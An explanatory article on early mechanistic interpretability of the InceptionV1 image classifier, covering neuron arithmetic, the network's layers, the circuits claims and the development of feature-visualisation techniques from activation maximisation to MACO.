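# Reverse engineering neural networks from their weights: the early work on single neurons in vision models

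## What reverse engineering a neural network means, and the network it was tried on

A neural network is a program made of many small calculating units, called neurons, connected by learned numbers, called weights. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to recover the algorithm a trained network runs by studying these parts directly. The field's first sustained attempt ran from about 2017 to 2021, first at Google and then at OpenAI, and focused on one image classifier from 2014, InceptionV1. The researchers generated images that strongly excite individual neurons, and concluded from these and other tests that some neurons detect edges, curves or dog heads. They then used the weights to work out how the simpler detectors combine to form the more complex ones.

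Researchers have to recover the algorithm because nobody wrote it. Engineers choose a network's layout, but a training procedure sets the weights, repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples, which for InceptionV1 were labelled photographs. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) remark in *Curve Detectors* that this procedure gave the network no explicit incentive to form meaningful neurons, because only the final label counted. Researchers therefore have to study the trained network to find out whether it contains a curve detector.

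### A program without variable names

Chris Olah, the researcher most closely associated with this work, compares reverse engineering a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program. Programmers write source code with named variables, and a compiler turns it into machine instructions, usually dropping the names. Someone who has only the compiled file can read every instruction and still not know what the program does. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) gives the example y = x + 5, which can't be understood without knowing what x and y stand for. In Olah's comparison, the network's weights correspond to the program's instructions, and its activations, the numbers its neurons output while processing a particular image, correspond to the contents of memory.

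In his 2020 conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah showed a list of variables such as is_line, is_curve and is_wheel, each set equal to a row of question marks. He then divided the job into two steps, first correctly understanding all the neurons and then understanding the weights connecting them. The order matters because a weight is just a number until we know what the neurons it connects detect. Suppose a weight of 0.4 runs from neuron 57 in one layer to neuron 112 in the next. If neuron 57 detects wheels and neuron 112 detects cars, the weight means that a wheel counts in favour of a car.

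This dependence helps explain why researchers had seldom looked at most of a network's weights. Weights in the first layer connect directly to the red, green and blue values of pixels, so anyone can display them as small pictures. Deeper weights connect neurons to other neurons and are not as easy to interpret. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) believed that the circuits project was the first to map weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms. They found the neglect odd, because neuroscientists would very much like to have the same data about brains. A map of the connections in a brain shows which neurons touch which, but not how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits. In an artificial network, researchers can read all of this directly from the weights.

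Most interpretability research on image classifiers at the time aimed to explain individual predictions rather than reverse engineer the network. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes the dominant method as gradient-based saliency, which highlights the pixels in a photograph that matter most to the network's answer. A saliency map for a photograph of a husky might highlight the ears, but it doesn't show how the network got from ears to "husky" or what it would do with another photograph.

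Olah argues for the more laborious aim because a network has too many possible inputs to test. InceptionV1 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers per image, and nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the combinations. With saliency maps, researchers study the network's behaviour only near one input at a time. A programmer can understand a program's code instead of testing every input, because the code is a finite description that covers them all. InceptionV1's weights are also a finite description. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) lists parameter counts for the design that add up to only about 6.8 million.

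Olah was once quite invested in the idea that it would be enough to understand a network on real photographs, which occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. He gave this up because even that part is too large. An arbitrary object could enter any natural photograph from any side, and each such possibility is another way for the image to vary. He also accepts that nobody should expect short explanations or a fixed recipe from his alternative, and he expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large and complicated program.

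### What one neuron computes

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, or as three grids for a colour image, one each for red, green and blue. A neuron in a convolutional network has a small grid of weights, called a kernel, for each input grid. The network lays these kernels over a patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the number underneath it, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. The sum is the neuron's pre-activation. A function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) then sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, which gives the neuron's activation at that position.

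The kernel then shifts to the next position and the same calculation repeats with the same weights. This sliding operation is convolution. It yields a whole grid of activations, one for each position in the image, and the early papers refer to that grid, with its single set of weights, as one neuron. (Other authors say "channel" or "feature map".) In symbols, the pre-activation $z_k$ and activation $a_k$ of neuron $k$ at position $(x, y)$ are

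$$z_k(x,y) = b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} W_{c,k}(i,j)\; a_c(x+i,\; y+j), \qquad a_k(x,y) = \max\bigl(0,\; z_k(x,y)\bigr)$$

where $c$ runs over the input grids, $i$ and $j$ run over the cells of the kernel, $W_{c,k}(i,j)$ is the weight in one cell, and $b_k$ is the bias. A positive weight means that activity in that cell excites the neuron, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it.

A small case shows how such numbers can amount to a detector. Take a greyscale strip three pixels high and five wide, dark on the left and bright on the right, and a three-by-three kernel with a bias of −1:

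```
        image                  kernel
0.1  0.1  0.9  0.9  0.9      -1   0  +1
0.1  0.1  0.9  0.9  0.9      -1   0  +1
0.1  0.1  0.9  0.9  0.9      -1   0  +1
```

With the kernel over the first three columns, the left-hand weights contribute 3 × (−1 × 0.1) = −0.3, the middle ones contribute nothing, and the right-hand ones contribute 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. The products sum to 2.4, and the bias reduces that to 1.4, which ReLU leaves unchanged because it is positive. Over the last three columns, where everything is equally bright, the left and right contributions cancel, so the pre-activation is −1 and the activation is zero. If the strip is reversed so that the bright side is on the left, the products at the edge sum to −2.4, the pre-activation is −3.4, and the neuron again outputs zero. So this neuron detects vertical edges with the dark side on the left. The bias sets a threshold, so the neuron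 activates only when the right side is brighter than the left by more than a third of the brightness scale.

We could read that off the nine weights because the inputs were brightnesses. The next layer's inputs are the activations of the first layer's neurons, with one grid for each neuron. A neuron in this layer might combine several edge detectors at staggered positions to detect longer lines. Without ReLU, it would compute a weighted sum of weighted sums, which is equivalent to a single weighted sum, so extra layers would add nothing.

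### InceptionV1

Szegedy and colleagues, most of them at Google, designed the network for the 2014 ImageNet Large-Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, where it set a new state of the art. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and the challenge was to sort them into 1,000 classes. Some classes, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog, are hard even for people to tell apart. The designers named their entry GoogLeNet after LeNet, an early convolutional network, and used "Inception" as the codename for the general design. The interpretability papers call the network InceptionV1.

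The first three layers, conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2, are ordinary convolutions in sequence. Nine blocks follow, named mixed3a to mixed5b (often shortened to 3a, 5b and so on), and each splits into four parallel branches. The first branch applies one-by-one kernels, which combine the neurons of the layer below at a single position. The second applies three-by-three kernels, and the third applies five-by-five kernels. The fourth takes the largest value in each neighbourhood (max pooling) and then applies one-by-one kernels. The block lays the outputs of the four branches side by side to form one layer. In mixed3a, the branches supply 64, 128, 32 and 32 neurons, for a total of 256.

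Large kernels over many inputs take a lot of computation, so Szegedy and colleagues put a narrow layer of one-by-one kernels in front of the three-by-three and five-by-five ones. In mixed3b, the five-by-five branch first reduces the 256 neurons of mixed3a to 32. This makes the weights harder to read, because no weight directly connects a neuron in mixed3a to a five-by-five neuron in mixed3b. The interpretability researchers usually approximated the connection by multiplying the two sets of weights together, ignoring the ReLU between them. This gives 5 × 5 × 256 = 6,400 numbers for each neuron in that branch.

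The table below gives the layers as Szegedy and colleagues describe them, with the receptive field added. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) defines the receptive field as the region of the input that produces a given feature. For a neuron, this is the square of pixels that can affect its activation at one position. The field grows with depth. Its width in a new layer is $r + (k-1)s$, where $r$ is the width of the field in the layer below, $s$ is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions there, and $k$ is the width of the new kernel. Conv2d0 has kernels seven pixels wide, so its field is also seven pixels wide. Its kernels move two pixels at a time, and max pooling between some of the later layers increases this spacing further, so small kernels in later layers cover much more of the picture.

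| Layer | Kernel sizes | Grid of positions | Neurons | Receptive field, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | 112×112 | 64 | 7×7 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 56×56 | 64 | 11×11 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 56×56 | 192 | 19×19 |
| mixed3a | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 | 28×28 | 256 | up to 59×59 |
| mixed3b | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 | 28×28 | 480 | up to 91×91 |
| mixed4a to mixed4e | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 | 14×14 | 512 to 832 in each | 171×171 in mixed4a, then the whole image |
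| mixed5a, mixed5b | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 | 7×7 | 832 and 1,024 | the whole image |

After mixed5b, the network averages each neuron's activations over all positions, and a final set of weights turns the 1,024 averages into a score for each of the 1,000 classes.

The figures for the receptive field are upper limits. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the pixels with real influence fill only a fraction of the theoretical square and that their influence follows a bell curve. The limits can still rule out some explanations without an experiment. A neuron in conv2d2 can't be a dog detector in a photograph where the dog's head is 150 pixels across, because its field is at most 19 pixels wide. One would expect the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers to detect edges, textures and simple shapes.

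Distill, the online journal that published most of this research, put the whole network at around 10,000 neurons, and called that large but within reach of a group effort. The layers in the table add up to only 5,808, so the round figure presumably includes the narrow layers inside the branches and the units that output class scores. Either count is small enough for a few people to study each neuron by hand, as the researchers planned to do.

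### From DeepDream to circuits

The line of work goes back to 2015, when Google researchers trying to visualise how networks process images ended up with psychedelic pictures and released the code as DeepDream. In 2017, *Feature Visualization*, by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, applied the same family of techniques to individual neurons. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes this as a shift from what is "interesting to the network" to what single neurons do. Neither step involved the weights. Olah first tried to explain neurons by their weights in 2018, and soon afterwards he started Clarity, an interpretability team at OpenAI.

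According to the author notes in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), Gabriel Goh found the first wiring pattern that recurred in different parts of the network. Nick Cammarata extended the analysis to larger and deeper groups of neurons and studied curve detectors in detail. Ludwig Schubert studied a family of neurons that respond to a change from coarse to fine texture. *Zoom In* was the first article in the Circuits thread, a series of short articles that the journal Distill published from March 2020 to April 2021. Distill advised readers to treat the articles as early-stage exploratory research.

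Olah also coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in these years, and Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first public use to the Circuits thread. He wanted to distinguish the work from saliency maps, which several studies had by then questioned. He later said that a senior colleague at Google Brain, Google's AI research group, had been so put off by saliency maps that he dismissed all of interpretability, and that he needed a way to signal to such people that he meant something else.

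The word caught on after 2021, by which time members of the team had moved to the AI company Anthropic and begun studying language models. Its meaning has since broadened, and Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current uses: research that establishes causal mechanisms inside a network, any research on a network's internals, the work of a particular community, and all interpretability research. The vision work clearly counts as research on internals. It is less clear how much of it establishes causal mechanisms, and this has to be judged experiment by experiment. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that most early work in the field doesn't meet the strictest recent definition, which requires a complete causal path from input to output.

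### Three claims and a test

*Zoom In* set out what would have to be true for the project to make sense. Olah and colleagues put it as three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features to form circuits, which researchers can also rigorously study and understand.
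3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. This is the universality claim.

They called all three claims speculative and said that others had already made versions of the ones about features and universality. They were following the example of Theodor Schwann, who in 1839 made three claims about cells. The first two are still accepted in modern biology, but the third turned out to be badly wrong. They thought it was worth stating a strong position clearly even if part of it might be wrong. They also meant the claims partly as advice on useful ways to look at a network, so a reader who doubts they are true could still try them as a method.

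Olah and colleagues formally define a feature as any function that assigns a number to the input. The features of a network are directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in one layer, such as 0.8 times the activation of one neuron plus 0.6 times that of another. A single neuron is the simplest case. By this definition every direction is a feature, including arbitrary mixtures nobody would care about. The first claim has content because it also asserts that the features are typically meaningful, in that they respond to some property of the input that a person can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear.

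In 2022, Olah was still dissatisfied with the definition of a feature. If features must be things people can articulate, any that people don't understand are excluded by definition. If every function of the input counts, a "car and cat detector" is as good a feature as a car detector, which seemed wrong to him because only the car detector corresponds to something in the world. He preferred to define features as the independent units into which a network's activations can be decomposed, or as the things to which a network would devote a neuron each if it had neurons to spare. Bereska and Gavves's review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) still describes the notion as "central yet elusive".

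Although any direction might be a feature, Olah starts with single neurons because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes features tend to line up with individual neurons. Similarly, programmers tend to keep one item per byte when a processor operates on bytes. There are many exceptions to this tendency. Olah and colleagues had already found polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, and regarded them as a major obstacle.

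A circuit, in their usage, is a set of features in the network and the weights between them. Many of the circuits they studied have fewer than a dozen features. The weight between two neurons in adjacent layers is the one in the network, or a small grid of weights for a convolution. The weight between two directions $u$ and $v$ is $u\,W\,v^{\top}$, where $W$ is the matrix of weights between the layers. This is the sum of all the neuron-to-neuron weights, each multiplied by the components of $u$ and $v$ for the two neurons it connects.

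Researchers had no agreed way of judging claims like these. Olah and colleagues describe two common proposals, benchmarks that score an interpretability method and user studies that check whether people find it helpful. Both measure usefulness, but Olah and colleagues wanted to know whether statements about a network are true. They proposed using falsifiability, the standard of the natural sciences. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change.

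The edge detector above easily passes this test. If the explanation of its nine weights is right, reversing all their signs should produce a neuron that outputs 1.4 where the bright side is on the left and zero where it is on the right, and the arithmetic confirms this. Olah and colleagues made the same point about small circuits in general, saying that questions about their behaviour become questions of mathematics. But a true statement about a dozen neurons does not explain why the network labels a photograph "husky". They only hoped that, with enough effort, explanations of such large-scale behaviour could be broken down into small statements like these.

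The test also needs a specific prediction. Cutting a neuron's largest excitatory weights will lower its activation whatever it detects, so correctly predicting that it will respond less is little evidence for the explanation. A better test is to predict which images the neuron will stop responding to and which it will still respond to, since that prediction could fail if the explanation is wrong.

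## Finding what a neuron responds to by optimising its input

Researchers can display a first-layer neuron's weights as a picture, but this doesn't work for deeper neurons, so they search for an image that activates the neuron as strongly as possible. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced this search as activation maximisation. It later became better known as feature visualisation, and by 2017 researchers had used it to make pictures for every neuron in InceptionV1.

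### The best input for a neuron

Consider a neuron with two inputs, weights of 3 and 4, and no bias or ReLU. Its activation is $3x_1 + 4x_2$, which has no maximum, because doubling both inputs doubles it. Erhan and colleagues therefore compared only inputs of the same length, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared values. Among inputs of length 1, (1, 0) gives an activation of 3 and (0, 1) gives 4. The best is (0.6, 0.8), which gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. This input is the weights divided by their length, which is 5. The same holds for any neuron that computes only a weighted sum of its inputs, so the best input for a first-layer neuron is a scaled copy of its kernel.

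This shortcut stops working a few layers up, because the image determines which sums the ReLUs on the way set to zero. Researchers can still compute the gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the activation would rise if that value increased slightly. Training uses the same kind of calculation, called backpropagation, to adjust the weights while the images stay the same. In activation maximisation, the weights stay the same and the image changes:

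1. Freeze the trained weights.
2. Fill an image with random noise.
3. Run the image through the network and record the activation of the chosen neuron.
4. Use backpropagation to compute the gradient of that activation with respect to every pixel value.
5. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image.
6. Return to step 3, and stop when the activation no longer rises much or after a set number of steps.

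Step 5 is $x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\partial a/\partial x$, where $x$ is the image, $a$ is the activation and $\eta$ is the step size. The aim of the whole search is

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x}\;\bigl[\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)\,\bigr]$$

where $R(x)$ is a penalty for images with some unwanted property and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. A penalty can do the same job as a fixed length. If $R(x)$ is the squared length $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and $\lambda$ is 2.5, the best input for the neuron with weights 3 and 4 is again (0.6, 0.8).

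When a ReLU outputs zero, its gradient is also zero and gives no direction for the next step. Erhan and colleagues maximised the neuron's pre-activation, which avoids this problem for the chosen neuron. They used small networks trained without labels on 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 by 12 pixel patches of natural photographs. For each neuron, they ran the search from nine random starting images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern. Some neurons in the third layer responded most strongly to shapes resembling digits, and others to corners. When they fed each neuron's pattern to the whole layer, it mostly excited the neuron it came from.

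On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, optimising from different starting inputs no longer led to a single answer. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked earlier because the data were simple. They thought it might be unrealistic, as images grew larger, to expect one simple picture of what a neuron in a higher layer responds to, but that convolutional networks might help.

### Choosing what to maximise

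Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, were to their knowledge the first to apply the method to a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They maximised the network's score for a class, such as goose or dumbbell, so the resulting image showed what counted as evidence for that class. They started from a uniform image instead of noise and penalised the sum of the squared pixel values.

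A network like this one produces a raw score $S_c$ for each class $c$, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Maximising the probability of one class can produce an image that lowers the scores of all the other classes instead of raising its own. Suppose there are only two classes, husky and cat, each with a score of 2 and therefore a probability of 0.5. If the cat score falls to −5, the probability of husky rises to 0.999, although the image contains no more evidence of a husky than before. Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising both the probability and the logit, which is the score before softmax, and got clearer pictures from the logit. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert report the same result, but they mention another possible explanation, that softmax may simply make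 the optimisation harder.

The same procedure works for any quantity that has a gradient. These are the main choices:

| Objective | Quantity to maximise | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| One position | a neuron's activation at a single position | what excites the neuron in one place |
| Channel | a neuron's activations at all positions together | what the neuron detects in general |
| Layer (DeepDream) | the squared activations of all neurons in a layer | what the layer as a whole responds to |
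| Class logit | the score for one class before softmax | what counts as evidence for the class |

*Feature Visualization* mostly shows images made with the channel objective. Since activation at any position counts towards the total, these images tend to contain many copies of the same pattern. The objective can also be a direction, meaning a weighted sum of neurons' activations. When the researchers optimised the sum of a neuron that responds strongly to black-and-white images and one that responds strongly to mosaics, they got a black-and-white mosaic.

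The layer objective produced DeepDream's psychedelic pictures. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, started from an ordinary photograph and repeatedly strengthened whatever a chosen layer had detected in it. The effect grows with each step because the objective squares the activations. The gradient of $a^2$ is $2a$ times the gradient of $a$, so a neuron with an activation of 3 affects the next step three times as much as it would with an activation of 1. If part of a cloud slightly resembles a bird, the neurons that detect birds are weakly active. The first step makes the cloud a little more like a bird, which gives these neurons more influence on the next step. After enough steps, a detailed bird appears in the sky.

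Mordvintsev and colleagues got strokes and simple ornaments when they applied DeepDream to low layers, and whole objects when they applied it to high ones. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, and a network trained mostly on animals covered the clouds with animals. DeepDream therefore gives an impression of how abstract a layer's features are. But it mixes the contributions of hundreds of neurons and depends heavily on the starting photograph, so the channel objective is better for finding out what one neuron detects.

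Google's announcement of *Feature Visualization* describes the optimised images for InceptionV1 as progressing from edges in the early layers, through textures, patterns and parts, to objects in the later layers.

### Why not collect photographs instead

A simpler way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run many photographs through the network and keep those that activate the neuron most. Erhan and colleagues considered this first and found several problems. They did not know how many photographs to keep for each neuron, or how to work out what the photographs had in common. A high activation might also come from only part of a photograph, and it isn't easy to tell which part by looking.

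*Feature Visualization* adds the more basic objection that photographs do not separate the causes of an activation from things that merely occur alongside them. Suppose the photographs that activate a neuron most all show a dog on grass. The neuron might detect dogs, grass or both. An optimised image containing a dog but no grass would be some evidence that the dog matters, because the search started from noise and each step followed the gradient of the activation.

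Mordvintsev and colleagues give an example in which the correlated object did matter. Their optimised images for the class "dumbbell" always showed dumbbells with a muscular arm attached. They suggested that every dumbbell in the training photographs might have had an arm holding it. Looking at photographs of weightlifters would not have shown whether the arm contributed to the score.

The photographs that most excite a neuron can also be too narrow a sample. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) built a tool that displays every neuron's activations live while someone moves objects in front of a webcam. The nine photographs that most excited one neuron in their network all showed dog faces, but the neuron also responded to flowers on a blanket in another image. The optimised images for the neuron partly showed this response, but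 anyone looking only at the top nine photographs would have missed it.

Optimisation is also more flexible because it doesn't depend on what the dataset contains. Researchers can ask how an image would have to change for a second neuron to become active as well, or follow how a feature develops during training. Photographs, however, are real, varied and available at every level of activation, while plain optimisation gives one extreme example. The InceptionV1 researchers used both, and often checked a guess from an optimised image against photographs. Later experiments tested how far the optimised images should be trusted.

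### Why the plain procedure gives noise

Steps 1 to 6 on their own usually give an image full of fine-grained noise that activates the neuron strongly and means nothing to a person. This happens partly because an image has so many pixel values, 150,528 in InceptionV1's case. Suppose that a neuron responds roughly linearly to small changes in the image, with a weight of size 0.01 for each value, some positive and some negative. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record is 1/255. If we move every value by this amount in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by

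$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

and the image looks the same as before. If the changes had random signs instead, most would cancel out, and the sum would typically change by only about 0.015. A photograph is therefore very unlikely to contain the right pattern by chance, but the gradient directly gives the right sign for every pixel value.

Yosinski and colleagues cite earlier work that uses this locally linear behaviour to explain adversarial examples, images that a network misclassifies after changes too small for people to notice. In both cases, many tiny changes add up. The effect is weaker for neurons with small receptive fields. A neuron in mixed3a depends on at most 59 × 59 × 3 = 10,443 values, so the same calculation gives a rise of only 0.41.

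The sum explains why invisible changes can have a large effect, but not why the noise is so fine-grained, or "high frequency" (meaning that brightness changes many times over a short distance). "Feature Visualization" (2017) gave no full explanation, but suggested that strided convolutions and pooling played an important part. A strided convolution moves its kernel by more than one pixel at a time. In conv2d0, the seven-pixel kernels move by two, so pixels along each row alternately fall under four placements of the kernel and under three. In two dimensions, some pixels contribute to 16 placements and others to only 12 or 9. Backpropagation sums the gradient at each pixel over its placements, so a checkerboard pattern appears in the gradient even if nothing in the image would produce one. Max pooling adds to the unevenness, because only the largest value in each neighbourhood receives any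 gradient.

Yosinski and colleagues offer another tentative explanation. In the first layer of the networks they measured, the five edge detectors for the coarsest detail had an average activation of 90, while the five for the finest detail averaged 5.4. The fine-detail neurons would need larger weights to have a similar influence on the second layer. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by these same weights on its way back to the pixels, so the gradient would overrepresent fine detail.

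### Remedies and what they cost

To get recognisable images, researchers have to favour images that look natural in some respect. The more strongly they do so, the less certain they can be that what they see comes from the neuron.

The most direct remedy is to penalise fine detail. Researchers can add a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, known as total variation, or blur the image slightly after each step. Both also weaken real edges, because an edge is a large difference between neighbouring pixels. A bilateral filter reduces this problem somewhat, because it smooths the image while largely preserving edges.

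Yosinski and colleagues combined blurring with three other corrections. One shrinks all values a little at each step, so that a few extreme pixels can't dominate. Another sets pixels to zero if they are already close to it, and the third does the same to pixels that contribute little to the activation. These last two leave the main object on an empty background. The researchers tried 300 random combinations of strengths for the corrections and chose four that complemented each other. Some of the four showed fine detail, others showed smooth shapes, and some showed only the outlines of important regions. The style of a picture therefore depends a good deal on the settings, and Yosinski and colleagues recommended looking at all four together.

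Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step. The DeepDream researchers introduced the random shifts, called jitter, in 2015. Fine noise raises the neuron's activation only if each pixel lines up with the right weight. In the example above, if positive and negative weights alternated from pixel to pixel, shifting the noise by one pixel would turn a gain of 5.9 into a loss of 5.9. A picture of a dog's head still shows a dog's head after the same shift. The remedy depends on the neuron still responding to its real features after such small changes, which a detector for very fine stripes might not do.

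Researchers can also train a second network on real images to keep the results realistic. *Feature Visualization* describes how Nguyen and colleagues did this in 2016 with a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic image. They optimised the list of numbers instead of the pixels, so every candidate was an image the generator could produce. This gave the most photorealistic results at the time. However, if the picture shows a dog with four legs and a collar, it is hard to tell whether those details activate the neuron or whether the generator added them because dogs usually have them.

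The main technical contribution of the 2017 work was to change how the search describes an image. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies and orientations, and the Fourier transform computes how much of each wave it contains. In natural images, the coarse, low-frequency waves are much stronger than the fine ones. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert let the search adjust the waves instead of the pixels, and scaled the waves so that all frequencies had equal energy in typical images. If $z$ is the list of numbers that the search adjusts, $w$ is the list of scaling factors and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ converts waves back into pixels, the image is

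$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The scaling affects each step twice, once when backpropagation computes the gradient for $z$ and once when the new $z$ becomes an image. If a coarse wave has a scaling factor of 10 and a fine wave has a factor of 1, plain gradient ascent therefore changes the coarse wave 100 times as much for the same gradient in the image.

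Colours needed a similar adjustment. In photographs, the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together, so a step that changes only one of them is unusual. The researchers measured this correlation in the training images and replaced red, green and blue with three mixtures of them that vary independently.

Mathematicians call such a change of description preconditioning. It changes which of the best possible images the search approaches first, without changing what those images are or forbidding any others. The 2017 researchers found that the images looked better and developed faster, but they could not tell whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also steers it to different results. Without preconditioning, the search kept improving for as long as they were willing to run it, which suggests that it is just very slow. But preconditioning also seemed to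 reduce fine noise with all the other remedies turned off.

For most of the images in *Feature Visualization*, they combined the new description with random transformations. They ran each search for 2,560 steps with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each number separately, at a learning rate of 0.05. At every step they applied the following transformations in order:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
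2. Shift it at random by up to 16 pixels.
3. Rescale it by a factor chosen at random from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees chosen at random from −5 to 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

### Several images for one neuron

Even a clear image can mislead if it shows only one of the things a neuron responds to. Earlier researchers had sought variety by grouping a class's training photographs by their activations and making an image for each group, or by starting the optimisation from different photographs. The 2017 researchers optimised several images at once and added a term to the objective that rewards differences between them.

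The simplest measure of difference would compare the images pixel by pixel, but then the same dog's head in two different places would count as variety. So the researchers borrowed a measure of texture and style from work on artistic style transfer. For each image $p$, they computed a table called a Gram matrix, with an entry for every pair of neurons $i$ and $j$ in a layer:

$$G^{(p)}_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} a_i(x,y)\,a_j(x,y)$$

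The entry is large if the two neurons are active at the same positions, wherever in the image those positions are. To compare two images, the researchers wrote each table out as one long list of numbers, $g_p$, and computed the cosine of the angle between the lists. The diversity term is the negative sum of these cosines over all pairs:

$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_{p}\sum_{q\neq p} \frac{g_p\cdot g_q}{\lVert g_p\rVert\,\lVert g_q\rVert}$$

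Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so each cosine lies between 0 and 1. Four identical images score −12, which is −1 for each of the twelve ordered pairs, while four images score 0 if no two of their tables have nonzero entries in the same position. The search maximises this term together with the activations, which favours images that all excite the neuron but differ in texture.

Neuron 143 in mixed4a shows the benefit of the diversity term. Its ordinary optimised image had two eyes and edges that curved only downwards, which could suggest that the neuron detects the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and one had edges curving upwards. All of them had a fur-like texture, which suggested that the neuron responds mostly to fur. The researchers checked this against photographs and found it broadly correct. The neuron also responded to a photograph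 of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur, which is particularly good evidence because a detector for dog heads should not respond to a spoon.

In higher layers, the images optimised for a single neuron can show different objects. A neuron in mixed5a responded to several kinds of balls, and the images for one in mixed4e showed cats, foxes and cars, which have no obvious connection.

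The diversity term rewards any difference between the images, so irrelevant details such as stray eyes can appear just to set them apart. It also doesn't reliably separate natural categories. Someone studying the ball neuron might want one image of a football and another of a golf ball, but can get images that mix features of both. The researchers tried different forms of the term and said they did not yet understand the forms' relative merits.

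### Newer networks and newer methods

The 2017 method worked well on InceptionV1 but less well on many later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report that it fails on modern architectures no matter how many random transformations one adds. They used it to make images for every ImageNet class in a vision transformer, a more recent kind of network that divides an image into patches and relates them to each other. On average, these images had much more energy in the high frequencies than real photographs. Fel and colleagues argue that favouring low frequencies is no longer enough in these deep networks, because high frequencies eventually end up in the image anyway.

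Their method, MACO, makes this impossible. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests and troughs fall. Fel and colleagues fix all the magnitudes at their average values in real photographs, $r$, and optimise only the phases, $\varphi$:

$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Bigl[a\bigl(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\bigr)\Bigr]$$

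Here $\tau$ is a random transformation and $\mathbb{E}_{\tau}$ is the average over $\tau$. The search adjusts only the phases because people recognise objects mainly by phase. This halves the number of values to adjust, and the search needs only 256 steps and two kinds of transformation, noise and cropping.

Fel and colleagues tested their MACO images on six other classifiers. When the images were made from a ResNetV2, a deep convolutional network, the classifiers recognised the intended class in 82 to 97 per cent of MACO images, against 20 to 64 per cent of images made with the 2017 method. The researchers also asked 174 people to predict which of two partly covered versions of a photograph would excite a class output more. People who had first seen MACO images for that class did better than those who had seen images from the 2017 method, who did not do significantly better than people who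 had seen no optimised images. The study covered only the output layers of three networks, not including InceptionV1, so it gives little direct evidence about the earlier pictures of curve or fur detectors.

Fel and colleagues also measured how the random transformations affect the class score. In one vision transformer, images from the 2017 method averaged 3.22 with transformations and 12.4 without, although the images without them looked less natural by both of the study's measures. So the images that people find easiest to recognise are far from the ones that activate the network most. MACO also has a limitation, which its designers acknowledge. If a network relies on something unusual in real photographs, such as a very fine repeating pattern, an image with natural magnitudes may not be able to show it.

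Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, are less pessimistic about the older approach. They searched over Fourier waves for 1,000 steps, with random shifts, scaling and rotation, on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. By their reading, all four networks produced recognisable features for classes such as ladybird and pineapple, and the intermediate neurons in MobileNet, one of the convolutional networks, again progressed from edges through repeating patterns to fur and eyes. The transformer's images were more abstract and diffuse. These results don't necessarily contradict Fel and colleagues' result, since an image can contain a few recognisable features and still be hard to interpret.

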